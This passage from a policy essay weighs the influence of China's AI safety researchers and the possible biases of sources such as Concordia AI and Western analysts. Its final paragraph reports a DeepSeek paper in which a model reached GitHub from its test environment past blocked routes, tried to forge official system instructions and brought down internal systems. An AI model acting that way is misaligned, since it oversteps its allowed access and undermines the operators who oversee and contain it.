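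Triolo acknowledges a weakness in this account. He found little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory can demand access to companies' models before release, or that its results automatically affect whether regulators approve a model. If companies can skip its tests, the laboratory's testing agenda has limited force. Triolo also drew much of his evidence from panels and presentations at the World AI Conference, which Colville, in AI Under Heaven, called a "shopfront" for international audiences. He was describing the safety community, while Alvin Wang Graylin, who left the same conference much less hopeful, relied on contacts close to the regulators and on the laboratories.

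Kristy Loke's contribution to the same collection discusses Beijing's policy and does not judge the researchers. She argues that since 2023 Beijing has promoted AI while governing it, issuing narrow prohibitions and trying not to deter honest innovation. She expects the same approach to open-weight models, including risk tiers and tests before release, and sees little incentive for a blanket ban. The October export controls fit her forecast on bans because they grant automatic licences for open releases, but the tests she expects have not yet appeared.

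Loke also thinks Xi's distinction between "internal" and "external" risks overlaps with Western worries about uncontrollable AI and misuse. But Xi's categories look more like TC260's "inherent" and "derivative" risks, so they match the Western ones less closely than she suggests. This doesn't undermine her main argument, but it implies that the government had its own reasons to regulate.

In a separate article, *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, Loke contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. In the New York Times essay *China is scared of AI*, Chan (2026) gives a reason for this difference. Because Chinese companies have less computing power and are progressing more slowly, they believe AI is still a long way from rapidly improving itself, and policymakers seem to agree. If Chan is right,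 the researchers' main difficulty is persuading officials that the danger is close, since officials may already accept that it would be severe. CAICT's ranking of loss of control fits his explanation. Chan sees "limited signs" that Beijing is taking large-scale threats more seriously, with cyberattacks getting special attention.

### Concordia AI as source and participant

Much of what English-language readers know about Chinese AI safety comes from Concordia AI. It publishes a regular newsletter and a yearly report, *State of AI Safety in China*, whose July 2026 edition came with an interactive website. Foreign analysts who can't follow Chinese standards committees day by day depend on what it chooses to translate.

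Concordia was also involved in much of what it reports on, including the companies' safety commitments, Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework and the public warnings that its founder signs alongside Yao and Xue. None of its staff is known to sit on a Chinese government advisory committee, so any advice it gives officials probably goes through joint projects and personal contacts. Its funding does not appear to be well documented in public, which matters because a foreign foundation, a Chinese company and a local government would each give it different things to be careful about.

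Concordia has an interest in showing that Chinese work on safety is real and growing, because that makes Concordia useful to foreign partners. It also has to remain acceptable to the authorities in Beijing. Both pressures favour an encouraging account. Selection is probably a bigger problem than slant, because a newsletter on AI safety naturally covers the official documents that mention the subject and leaves out the many more AI policies that don't. Someone who reads only the newsletter could easily overestimate how much officials think about AI safety.

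Still, Concordia has repeatedly published evidence that its community's influence is limited, including the reports in AI Safety in China on CAICT's modest ranking of loss of control and on the gaps in Alibaba's safety work. An organisation trying to exaggerate that influence would have left these out. CSET, Geopolitechs and CSIS have translated some of the same government texts, so readers can check Concordia's account of those texts independently. Its hopeful forecasts deserve more caution than its reporting.

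Concordia also has ties to some of the analysts who assess the field. Loke was once an affiliate, according to DigiChina's *Kristy Loke*, and Carnegie held a workshop with Concordia in July 2025. These links are normal in a small field and aren't evidence of bias, but they make the verdicts less independent than a reader might assume from their number. Sheehan and Singer often write together, and the AI Frontiers article is largely a shorter version of the Carnegie Endowment study that Singer wrote with Elmgren and Guest. Treating these as separate confirmations would count much of the same evidence several times.

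### What analysts want and what they cannot see

Analysts who favour talks with China have a reason to conclude that the researchers are influential, since talks with people who have no influence would achieve little. Sheehan, for example, supports technical exchanges between American and Chinese experts. People who travel to persuade others also usually hope to find them open to persuasion. Elmgren went to China in the spring of 2026 with colleagues from two other American organisations, and Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) write in *Ahead of Beijing* that they made "the American case" on loss of control.

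The sceptics' work also affects what they notice. The China Media Project studies propaganda and censorship, so it's likely to notice censorship first in any Chinese document. Colville now works for a think tank that advises on security threats, which has more use for warnings than for reassurance. But analysts on both sides have made concessions they didn't need to make. Sheehan writes that American officials can't take Chinese assurances on safety at their word, and that they should walk away if China only wants to trade safety promises for chips. Colville reported Zeng's article prominently although it complicates his earlier argument.

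Chinese scholars know more about who advises whom, but they rarely assess the researchers' influence in public. Hong Yanqing came closest when he said that version 2.0 of the framework had brought existential risks into policy considerations. He was explaining an official document to the public, which gave him a reason to present the update as important. His wording is also careful, since a government can consider a risk without acting on it. He does not credit any researcher in the passage that Sheehan and Singer quote.

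None of these analysts can see the classified reports and leaders' comments that might settle the matter. They also lack some information about cybersecurity. Colville points out that since 2025 Chinese rules have required organisations to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Zhipu has taken down its public list of the software weaknesses that its GLM-5.3 model had found, and says future findings will go through state databases.

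Technical papers are one of the few remaining sources. In one, DeepSeek disclosed that a model had reached the website GitHub from its test environment although other routes were blocked, tried to forge official system instructions, and brought down internal systems. None of the papers Colville examined describes a model breaking out of a properly secured environment or damaging anyone else's systems, but the authorities may have received reports of worse incidents. If officials tightened a rule on AI agents after such a report, outsiders would see only the new rule and might credit the researchers for it.
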